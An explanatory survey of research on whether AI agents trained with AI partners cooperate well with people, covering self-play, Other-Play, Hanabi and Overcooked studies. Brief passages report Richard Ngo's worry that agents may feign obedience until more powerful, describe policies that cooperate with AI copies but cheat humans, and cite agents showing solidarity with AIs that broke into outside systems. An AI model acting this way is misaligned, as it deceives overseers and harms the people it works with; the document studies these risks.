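# Whether AI systems trained to cooperate with one another will also cooperate with humans

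## What it means for cooperation to carry over from AI partners to people

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, searching the web, editing files and sending messages. Developers often assign several agents to one job, and they have begun to train agents for this by rewarding the team's result. An agent's partners in this training are typically other AI agents, often copies of itself. After release, the agent also has to work with people, who set its tasks, edit the same files, and may want different things from one another. Whether cooperation learned with AI partners extends to people is an open question.

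Whether cooperation carries over to people has become a practical question because developers are changing how they get agents to work together. In 2025 many used written instructions. The prompt for Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic, gave agents fixed roles and set how many to start for a given task. That August, two researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that training would replace such prompts. They start from the gains of working in parallel. On Anthropic's own research test, several agents together beat a single one by 90.2%, though they used 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Agents that edit the same code have to avoid interfering with each other's work, and they do better if they share what they find. Engineers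 cannot write down in advance how to divide every possible task, so the researchers thought companies would probably use computing power to teach models to divide tasks themselves, much as training had already made the prompt "let's think step by step" unnecessary.

The prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists multi-agent orchestration among the features the company trained the model with, and *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from the open-model platform Hugging Face, includes an example of training agents to communicate that costs roughly $50 to run. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the cheapest and most common arrangement still trains only the lead agent and leaves the agents under it unchanged. Still, the direction seems clear enough, and Anthropic's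 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber all interactions involving people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

### Self-play and two kinds of game

Researchers train most of these systems with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action given what it has seen so far. The training procedure scores the outcome of the agent's actions with a number called the reward, then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

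In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced chess, Go and poker programs that beat the best humans without ever having practised against one, but this success is weak evidence of how well it prepares an agent to cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategy self-play looks for guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. A person who makes a strange move against a chess program therefore mostly hurts himself. The guarantee no longer holds when the two are on the same team, because the person's strange move hurts them both.

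Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of language-model agents in this way. A team is several copies of one model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each copy can message the others or read what they have sent whenever it likes. In one task, each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in ascending order. Every agent then gets the same reward:

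R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance spent)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The procedure runs eight separate teams on the same problem and reinforces everything that the members of the better teams wrote, messages included. An agent therefore earns credit for helping a teammate to the answer. After training, the teams succeeded 93% of the time.

The researchers then made one change, rewarding each agent only if its own list was correct, and success fell to 13%. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so they learned to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending altogether.

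The two versions belong to different families of game. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so nobody has a reason to hold back and only coordination can fail. In a mixed-motive game the players gain from cooperating, but each can also gain at the others' expense. What puts a task in one family or the other is whether interests conflict, and separate rewards do not always produce a conflict. In a second task, a search for the exit from a maze of rooms, agents with individual rewards did about as well as agents with a shared one, because reports from teammates helped each of them to find the exit for itself. (These are small models, two tasks and one training run per condition, so the exact figures may not last.)

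Common-payoff games are convenient for research, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" and holds that most real-world interactions have mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues agree that a successfully aligned agent, such as an assistant that does what its user wants, has purely common interests with its principal, but they treat this as an edge case. The same assistant will also deal with people whose interests may differ from its user's, including a seller it haggles with, a colleague it tries to schedule a meeting with, and a driver in the next lane.

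### High scores with copies, low scores with people

Some notation makes the question more exact. Write J(A, B) for the expected reward when policies A and B play together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define this quantity for games with a shared reward as

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and E takes the average over everything that chance decides. Self-play looks for the policy A with the highest J(A, A). The user needs a high J(A, H), where H is the way of acting of some person whom the developers have never met. Nothing in the training computes J(A, H).

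An agent can cooperate well with a copy of itself but poorly with people. In a hypothetical example, two partners write a ten-section report and earn a point for each section they finish without one overwriting the other. Under policy A, an agent claims a section by adding a blank line below its heading. A copy of the agent notices the line at once and works on another section. Suppose that seven in ten people never notice the blank lines, and the other three eventually work out what they mean. Under policy B, an agent claims a section by sending a short message, which takes a little time.

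| | With a copy of itself | With a person who misses the blank lines | With a person who catches on | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (blank lines) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Policy B (messages) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Training among copies uses only the first column of numbers, so it selects A over B, by 10 to 9. The user then gets 3.2 sections instead of the 8 that B would have delivered.

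Bad cooperation probably explains only part of the drop from 10 to 3.2. People are slower than language models, so even an ideal partner would probably get less done with a person than two copies get done together. A fairer comparison is with the best score that any policy could reach with the same people. If that is 8, then policy A falls short by 4.8 points, and the other 2 points of the drop come from having a human on the team.

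The notation also helps in reading claims that learned cooperation "generalises". Jha and colleagues trained with four agents and tested with up to sixteen. With eight and twelve agents, their teams were still far better at combining private numbers than the comparison teams, but with sixteen every method struggled. The result shows some generalisation to larger teams, but all the added members were copies of A, so J(A, H) remains unmeasured.

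### Three meanings of "cooperates with humans"

A low J(A, H) does not show what caused it, partly because nobody has settled what a cooperative agent is. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, describes a formal definition as "an ongoing area of research". Cooperation carrying over from AI partners to people can mean three things: that the agent can coordinate with a person, that it finds cooperating with a person worthwhile, and that it counts the person as someone to cooperate with at all. An agent can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

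The blank-line policy lacks only the ability to cooperate with people. Its reward depends on the joint result, and it treats a person like any other teammate, but most people cannot see its signals. Dafoe and colleagues give reasons to expect this kind of problem with machines, whose cooperation may rely on faster communication, invented languages that are hard to interpret, and strategies that work only with a narrow range of partners.

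An AI system can understand a person well and still have no incentive to cooperate with them. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of a mixed-motive game, in which each player has a separate reward. While both cooperate, each earns 3 points a round. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 5 points that round, and if the partner then cheats back, both earn 1 point in each remaining round. Against a copy that retaliates, cheating from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while steady cooperation earns 30. Against a person who doesn't notice the cheating or can't respond to it, cheating earns 50. A policy that chooses whichever of these options earns more points will cooperate with its copies and cheat the person. Understanding the person better would help it predict more reliably that they won't retaliate.

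The last possibility is easier to overlook. Call a policy inclusive if it cooperates with both human and AI partners, and discriminating if it cooperates with AI partners but not with people. In training that involves only AI agents, the two can behave identically and get the same score, J(A, A), because they differ only in situations that never come up. The reward then cannot favour either one. An experiment by Jha and colleagues shows how small the difference between the two could be. They drew teammates' names at random from a list running from agent_1 to agent_64, so that no policy could come to depend on a particular name. But every name on the list was an agent's name, so "share your number with your teammates" and "share your number with anything called agent" would have earned the same reward. There is no evidence that the models learned the narrower rule, but the experiment included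 no people, so it could not have shown which rule they learned.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course includes an exercise on what might go wrong if an agent always receives, in every training environment, a list of which entities around it are also agents. One plausible answer is that the agent never has to learn to recognise other agents, so it could fail to notice a person who appears only as a few unlabelled edits in a shared file.

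Real failures will often mix these causes. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who do things like inch forward at an intersection. Much of that is a failure to read a signal that any local driver understands. But there is also some conflict of interest, because the driver who inches forward wants to go first. A car that always gives way would be stuck at the intersection even if it read him correctly. More practice with copies of itself would not help the car read the signal or handle the conflict.

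### Ngo's worry, and a reason for optimism

Two blog posts by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of the idea that agents might exclude people from their cooperation entirely. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), he imagined general AI arising from large groups of agents in simulated worlds. Their stated reward might be trivial, such as gathering virtual food, but the agents would mainly be shaped by one another, since they might invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to get more food. Ngo expected that motives useful in nearly every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, would be hard to remove later with a little extra training on real tasks. An agent could respond to that training by giving up the old motive, or by keeping it and concluding that it should look obedient until it has more power. Ngo thought the second response likelier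 because it takes just one additional inference.

In a follow-up that September, he proposed ways to train agents towards obedience. He acknowledged that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents and still not want to obey humans, because humans are so different from anything they had obeyed before. Such agents would be discriminating, in the terms used here.

Ngo ran no experiment and relied on analogies with human evolution, which he presented as intuition pumps. Still, the worry needs only one premise, which is easy to check, that people are absent or rare among the training partners. A reader commenting on the first post suggested how training could also shrink the range of partners that agents cooperate with. If agents earn rewards for following instructions, other agents gain by faking instructions ("bring food"), and training then favours agents that distrust every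 command not in the exact format they know. Those agents might also distrust a person who phrases a request in an unfamiliar way.

Ngo imagined agents that would have learned most of what they knew from one another. Today's language models first learn from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote, largely for other people, and only then train in teams. This difference should matter somewhat to whether their cooperation carries over to people. The models that Jha and colleagues used could read and write English before team training, and they learned to broadcast each of their private numbers about once, which a person could follow. i24NEWS's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتعلمون التضحية بأنفسهم*, an Arabic report, describes agents that gave up their own chances of finishing a task for the sake of the group. In it, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University goes further, suggesting that the countless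 examples of cooperation, solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing may influence how models act in groups.

He offers this as one of three hypotheses. The other two are that the agents gave in to pressure because their training had made them agreeable, and that training with shared goals had taught them to put the group first. His hypothesis also concerns how agents treat other agents. They made their sacrifices for a group of AI agents, some of which had gone beyond their assigned tasks and broken into outside systems. A model can learn solidarity from human writing and still apply it to the wrong group.

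The human text does change the starting point. J(A, H) might begin close to zero for agents trained only with one another, but it begins reasonably high for a language model. Team training that never measures J(A, H) could then raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

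## Why agents trained together develop habits people cannot follow

Most of the evidence on J(A, H) when training never measures it comes from cooperative games. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups trained agents only with AI partners and then asked people to play alongside them. These agents were small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, without the human text that language models start from, so their scores don't predict how language models would do. But the cause of their failures with people is more general, because practice among copies rewards every habit the copies share, whether or not anyone else has it.

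### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking first. If they pull the same lever, they both receive its payout, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and pay 1.0, while the tenth pays 0.9.

An agent in self-play begins by pulling levers more or less at random. Suppose that by luck it pulls lever six slightly more often than the others. So does its copy, which means that lever six produces matches slightly more often, and training then makes both of them pull it more. Eventually they pull nothing else and earn 1.0 every time. Another training run, starting from different random numbers, might end at lever two. Each run has arrived at a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of coordinating and works only if both partners use it. (Driving on the right is a convention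 in the same sense.)

Two agents from separate runs will choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11. They would have done far better with the 0.9 lever, which both can find without prior agreement because it is the only one that differs from the rest. But self-play trains agents to avoid it, because an agent paired with a copy of itself gets 1.0 by matching on any other lever and only 0.9 by matching on this one.

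Researchers call the pairing of separately trained agents cross-play. They train several agents, let each play with all the others, and compare the average score with the score agents get when playing with copies of themselves. A large gap means that the agents depend on conventions their new partners don't share. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy substitute for tests with people. If an agent can't cooperate with another agent trained the same way, it is unlikely to cooperate with a human.

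### What Other-Play fixes

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, keeps self-play but scrambles the labels. Before each practice game, the procedure gives each player its own random renaming of whatever could be swapped without changing the game. In the lever game, those are the nine equal levers. Self-play maximises J(A, A), while Other-Play maximises

J_OP(A) = E_φ[ J(A, φ(A)) ]

where φ is a random renaming and φ(A) is the same policy acting under the new names. Take a policy that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls its favourite among the nine. Its expected rewards are

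- in self-play: 0.9p² + (1 − p)²
- in Other-Play: 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

In the lever game, two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers give 1.0 and a tenth gives 0.9. An agent chooses the tenth with probability p and otherwise chooses its favourite of the nine. Self-play does best at p = 0, with a reward of 1.0, because the partner is a copy with the same favourite. In Other-Play the partner's favourite could be any of the nine, so their favourites match only one time in nine and the best choice is p = 1. The agent then gets 0.9 instead of 1.0 with its copy, but it also gets 0.9 with any stranger who learned the same way.

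The method has several limits. Someone has to specify the symmetries, which is easy for levers and much harder for, say, a shared codebase. It also needs an option that stands out. With ten levers that all give a reward of 1.0, Other-Play can do no better than chance, an average reward of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this objection and proposes that agents observe what their partner is attending to, so they can settle on a choice during the game. Some conventions also survive the renaming. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which players choose levers twice, seeing each other's first choice before making the second. If they matched the first time, both could repeat their choice or both could switch. Either policy is optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will fail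 with one that switches.

A more basic mismatch is that Other-Play ignores names by design, while people coordinate by names and shared associations all the time. Two friends who have lost each other in New York will each think of a place that stands out to anyone who knows the city. Levers numbered one to ten aren't interchangeable to a person, who may well choose number one. Language models could have picked up similar preferences from human text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has language models play a repeated lever game and gives each player its own random numbering of the levers, so that the numbers can't help the players coordinate.

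Other-Play has worked well between AI partners. Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same code, but agents from two companies that each wrote their own version might cooperate poorly. To check this, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used 22 variants of the training code to train 176 Other-Play agents on a cooperative game called Yokai. They dropped the 11 variants whose agents played badly even with themselves. Agents from the remaining variants averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, not a meaningful difference. The test covered one game and included no people.

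### Human partners in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why a human's mistake hurts an agent more when the human is a teammate than an opponent. In the competitive game, the agent goes right because that guarantees it at least 3 points even against a skilled opponent, more than going left would. When the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 instead. In the cooperative game, the agent goes left because a skilled partner would then bring them both 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

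To measure this loss in a richer setting, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both players earn 20 points for every soup served. Each of the five kitchens poses a different problem. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and another splits the ingredients and equipment so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.

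The researchers compared agents trained through self-play, agents trained by playing with one another in a population of three, and a planner that computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks. None of these used human data. Another agent trained with a human model, a program that imitates people, which the researchers built from about 16 recorded games between humans in each kitchen. They held back half of the recordings to build a second human model, which served as an unfamiliar test partner.

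The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. With the test partner, they struggled to match even a program that simply imitated human play, while the agent that had practised with a human model did much better. Some drop in score was inevitable because the test partner was a mediocre cook. To measure that drop, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test partner and used its score as the standard. The self-play agents fell far short of that standard too, so the partner's mediocre cooking can't explain the whole drop.

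Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with a human model earned more than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, both differences were statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the population agents). But the researchers had removed 41 games, many because the participant had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance, at p = .06. Practising with a human model does seem to help an agent work with real people, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the simulations suggest.

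The agents' mistakes were often mundane. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one, so it stood waiting for a soup there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its play relied on everyone walking in one direction. People walked in either direction, so the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way.

People also learned to work around these habits. Some noticed that the agent always took the same route to the serving counter, so they kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the human model, which couldn't adapt. If so, the team's score understates the agent's failure to coordinate, because the person is compensating for it.

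The human model may instead have helped only because it behaved more randomly than a copy of the agent, which exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues find this unlikely, since the planner could handle any situation and still did badly with the test partner. But they trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they concede that having to master many kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits. Later methods that train agents with many partners build on that possibility.

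### Hanabi with learned and rule-based partners

In Overcooked, a person can at least see where the agent is going. The card game Hanabi is harder because good play depends on understanding what a partner means. Two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player holds their cards facing outward and so sees only the partner's. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a few hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are limited, players give them extra meanings, called conventions.

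When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI, learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero together. Hu and colleagues then applied Other-Play by randomly renaming the colours. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the random starting point and the network design, and obtained these average scores:

| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs |
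|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column shows no sign of a problem. In one pair of self-play agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed conventions that depend on a particular colour, but not all secret codes. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works even if the colours are renamed.

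Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three wrong plays ended 85% of the self-play agent's games early, compared with 45% of the Other-Play agent's. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Other-Play also scored higher in cross-play, but only by about one point, which badly understated its advantage of more than six points with people.

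A score of 15.75 is close to the 15.0 that an earlier hand-written agent, designed to play well with humans, had averaged with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the Other-Play agent directly with a hand-written one. Each of the 29 participants played three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows rules written by a person, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and to be the one participants preferred.

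Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but so few people took part that this doesn't prove the two were equally good. Participants' preferences were much clearer: they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it understood them better. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", after the Other-Play agent had ignored several hints.

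The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes that knowledge useless. They also point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners that have also trained to play with strangers. But human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards.

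Unreadable conventions may not account for all of the dislike. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites earlier research in which people gave Hanabi agents lower ratings for plainly bad moves, such as throwing away a playable card. To a human partner, a blunder and a secret signal can look the same. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that an agent's scores with AI partners, in self-play and cross-play, may be only weak to moderate predictors of whether people like playing with it.

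### Measuring the conventions themselves

A low cross-play score shows that two agents have different conventions, but not what they are. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), a paper from the Honda Research Institute, examines conventions more closely. It starts from the exact chance that a card will fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Suppose this information leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of them playable. The card should then fail 5/8 of the time, or 62.5%. If players who take such risks fail only 30% of the time, their partner's hints must have conveyed more than their literal content. The difference, here 32.5 percentage points, is the convention gap.

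In recorded games between people, the gap was 26.2 points. When people played with AI partners, the gap on the humans' own plays was 16.4 points, and it depended heavily on the partner. When the agent gave informative hints but didn't reason about intentions, people failed on 34.4% of their plays and the gap was 6.2 points. When the agent chose hints by considering what the person would do next, people failed on 14.4% of their plays, although the cards they played looked about equally risky. The researchers conclude that developers should measure agents in games with humans, not only with other AIs.

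In simulated games between AI agents, the gap was −0.6 points, but this is weak evidence about learned habits because the agents followed hand-written rules. They also mostly played cards that were certain to succeed, which left little risk for a convention to reduce.

A second study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), used agents that do learn conventions, trained at five levels. Level 1 agents read a partner's moves only literally, and agents at each later level may read more into them. The gap grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, close to the human figure. Level 5 agents also played better than most people, averaging 24.16 points against 18.52 in the human games.

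Its conventions still differed from human ones. The researchers compared the gap across 21 kinds of situation. Level 2 was much more like the human players than level 1, but in situations where people and agents use similar conventions, level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2. The biggest differences came after indirect hints, in which a player points to one card to tell the partner to play another. Cards played straight after an indirect colour hint had a gap of 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5, and such plays were about nine times as common among people. The pattern recurred in 1,858 games from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a standard test of how well agents coordinate with humans in Hanabi.

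The humans in both collections belong to an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players would probably look different. The study also did not pair these agents with people. Still, it counts against the hope that agents will develop human habits once they read their partners well enough. Level 5 infers a great deal from a hint, but it learned what hints mean from other agents.

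### Human teammates in Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Two famous projects appear to contradict this. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Pairs of players try to take the other side's flag while protecting their own. The agents practised only with and against one another, on maps that changed every game. They then played in a tournament with humans, 40 of them according to MIT Technology Review, and had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

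The tournament also included teams of one person and one agent, which beat pairs of agents about 5% of the time. No other team with a human in it beat a pair of agents. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never seen. But an agent could also improve a team through individual skill alone. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their shots, against 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. Aim therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' advantage, but navigation, reaction speed and other skills that need no teammate might.

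The 5% win rate is also hard to interpret. Two equally good pairs of agents should each win about half their games, so replacing one agent with a person made the pair much less likely to win. The person may have been the weaker player, or the agent may have been bad at working with them. Carroll and colleagues could separate these explanations in Overcooked because they knew how well a suitable partner would have done with the same human model, but the Capture the Flag tournament had no such comparison.

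The agents showed some teamwork, such as defending their base. At one stage they also followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they stopped doing this midway through training. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, said the agents were not really collaborating, at least not as humans do, by communicating. This is a demanding standard, since the agents had no way to communicate outside the game and people often coordinate without talking. Practice with 30 different partners probably made the agents less dependent on any one partner's quirks.

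OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, raises the same question. Its best-known tests, listed as benchmarks in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), were matches against people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams of humans and AI also performed well, but suspect this was due to the AI's individual ability. Siu and colleagues add that people found its style of play hard to understand even when it worked, and that participants in their Hanabi study had similar difficulty.

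Individual skill is probably the main explanation in both Capture the Flag and Dota 2, where a fast, accurate player is useful even if its teammates cannot predict what it will do. In Hanabi, a player who misreads hints loses the team's lives, and in the divided Overcooked kitchen neither cook can serve a soup without the other. The more a task depends on partners correctly guessing what each other means, the less an agent's own ability can make up for habits that people cannot follow.

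## Training with varied partners and models of people

Self-play gives an agent only one partner, so an obvious remedy is to give it many. Before each practice game, the training procedure draws a partner B at random from a collection P, and it looks for the policy A with the highest average score:

max_A E_{B∼P}[ J(A, B) ]

Ideally, P would consist of the people who will later work with the agent. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody knows the distribution of those people, so researchers build a collection of partners instead. These methods differ mainly in where the partners come from.

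Even a few suitable partners can change what an agent learns. Take the earlier example of an agent that claims sections of a report with blank lines or with messages. If a share q of the practice partners are copies and the rest miss the blank lines, the average scores are

- blank lines: 10q + 2(1 − q)
- messages: 9q + 8(1 − q)

Messages do better than blank lines whenever q is below 6/7, so training replaces the blank lines with messages once more than one partner in seven misses them. This works only if the partners differ in whether they notice the blank lines. Training with a thousand partners who type at different speeds but all notice the blank lines would leave the bad habit in place.

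### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a collection of partners for the cooking game Overcooked as part of a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play.

The first stage trains 32 agents separately, each in self-play. The agents differ only in their random starting point, but this is enough to give them different conventions. The procedure saves each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final score, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners from 32 training runs.

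In the second stage, a new agent practises with partners drawn at random from this collection. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. For example, if two cooks meet head-on and the partner always steps left, the agent has to notice this and choose its own side accordingly. It can do this because it has a memory of what the partner did earlier in the game. When a whole population learns together instead, its members tend to end up with the same habits.

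Practising with partners that can barely cook may look like a waste of time. Strouse and colleagues keep them because people also differ in skill, and an agent that has met only experts won't have learned what to do when its partner blocks the way or forgets the soup. To check how much the weaker versions matter, the researchers removed them and counted the soups delivered with several kinds of unfamiliar partner:

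| Test partner | Full method | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is unsurprising, since only the full method includes practice with untrained agents. The top row matters more because removing the weaker partners cut the score with a human model by more than half, and varying the neural networks' design recovered only part of the loss.

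The researchers then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The other agents included one trained through self-play, one from a population trained together, and one trained with a model of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' work. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of these. It used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

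The study does not establish that human data is unnecessary. It compared training with many artificial partners to training with a rather crude human model, built from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. A later study with different kitchens found the opposite result.

### Partners with preferences of their own

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play, weak or strong, were trained to maximize the game's score, but people may care about other things too. Yu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a kitchen where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are much further away. Every Fictitious Co-Play partner ended up making only onion soup. The final agent had therefore never trained with a partner that fetched tomatoes, and when one did, the agent added onions to the same pot and ruined the soup.

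Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a secret reward:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records a game event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each w is a randomly chosen weight that can make the partner seek or avoid the event. Each partner trains alongside another agent that pursues the official score. The procedure then discards near-duplicate partners and mixes the rest with an equal number of ordinary, score-seeking ones. The final agent trains with these 36 partners and is rewarded only for the official score. When a partner keeps using tomatoes, the agent's best option is usually to help make tomato soup.

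Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some secret reward makes it an equilibrium, meaning the partner could not do better by changing how it plays. This offers limited reassurance, because a secret reward of zero for everything meets that condition. Nothing the partner does can raise its reward, so every way of playing is an equilibrium. What the agent learns depends on which partners the random search finds, and people choose the events that the search can use.

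With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the Hidden-Utility agent averaged 277.9 points, while three agents trained only with score-seeking partners averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. This script is an extreme case, and the differences were smaller with human partners. Sixty volunteers, in five groups that each used a different kitchen, first played freely and ranked the agents, then tried to score as high as possible. They preferred the Hidden-Utility agent by a clear margin. Its scores were about the same as the others' in two simple kitchens and significantly higher in a harder one called Counter Circuit, where players can pass ingredients across a central counter. In another kitchen, which had many possible orders, it averaged 382.5 points, against 323.5 for the next best agent.

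In the tomato kitchen, the Hidden-Utility agent's benefit came from learning to help people who preferred tomatoes. It added a tomato to a half-filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, which none of the other agents ever did. Learning this barely lowered its score with people who preferred onions, which was 340.3 compared with 343.7 for the Fictitious Co-Play agent.

### Generated partners, and partners chosen for being difficult

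A collection of 36 or 96 partners still leaves gaps in the range of playing styles. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fill them by generating new partners. Their method, GAMMA, trains a model on recorded games to compress each player's behaviour into a short list of numbers, and to predict the player's next move from that list and the game so far. The numbers come to represent something like a playing style, so choosing new numbers produces a new partner, perhaps one whose style falls between those of two recorded players. The agent plays each practice game with a new generated partner.

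The recordings can come from simulated partners, people, or both. When human games are scarce, Liang and colleagues first train the model on simulated games, then adjust it with the human ones. They then average the numbers for the human games and generate partners mostly near that average.

The study tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-Strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes. In the harder kitchen, an agent that practised with partners generated by the model scored 88, while an agent that practised directly with the simulated partners used to build the model scored 64. Generating partners therefore raised the score by 38% without any new recordings. The simulated partners came from a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards partners for behaving unpredictably. The version adjusted with human games scored highest in both kitchens.

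This study's findings on human data also conflict with those of Strouse and colleagues. In the harder kitchen, practice with a simple human model was the best of the older methods, ahead of every method that used a collection of simulated partners. Perhaps simulated partners are less likely to find the ways people play when there are more ways to play, so even a few dozen human games include behavior that the simulated partners lack.

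Liang and colleagues note that the generator also reproduces gaps in the recordings it learns from. One of the simulated collections contained no partners that used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't use them either, and both agents based on this collection did badly with people in the harder kitchen.

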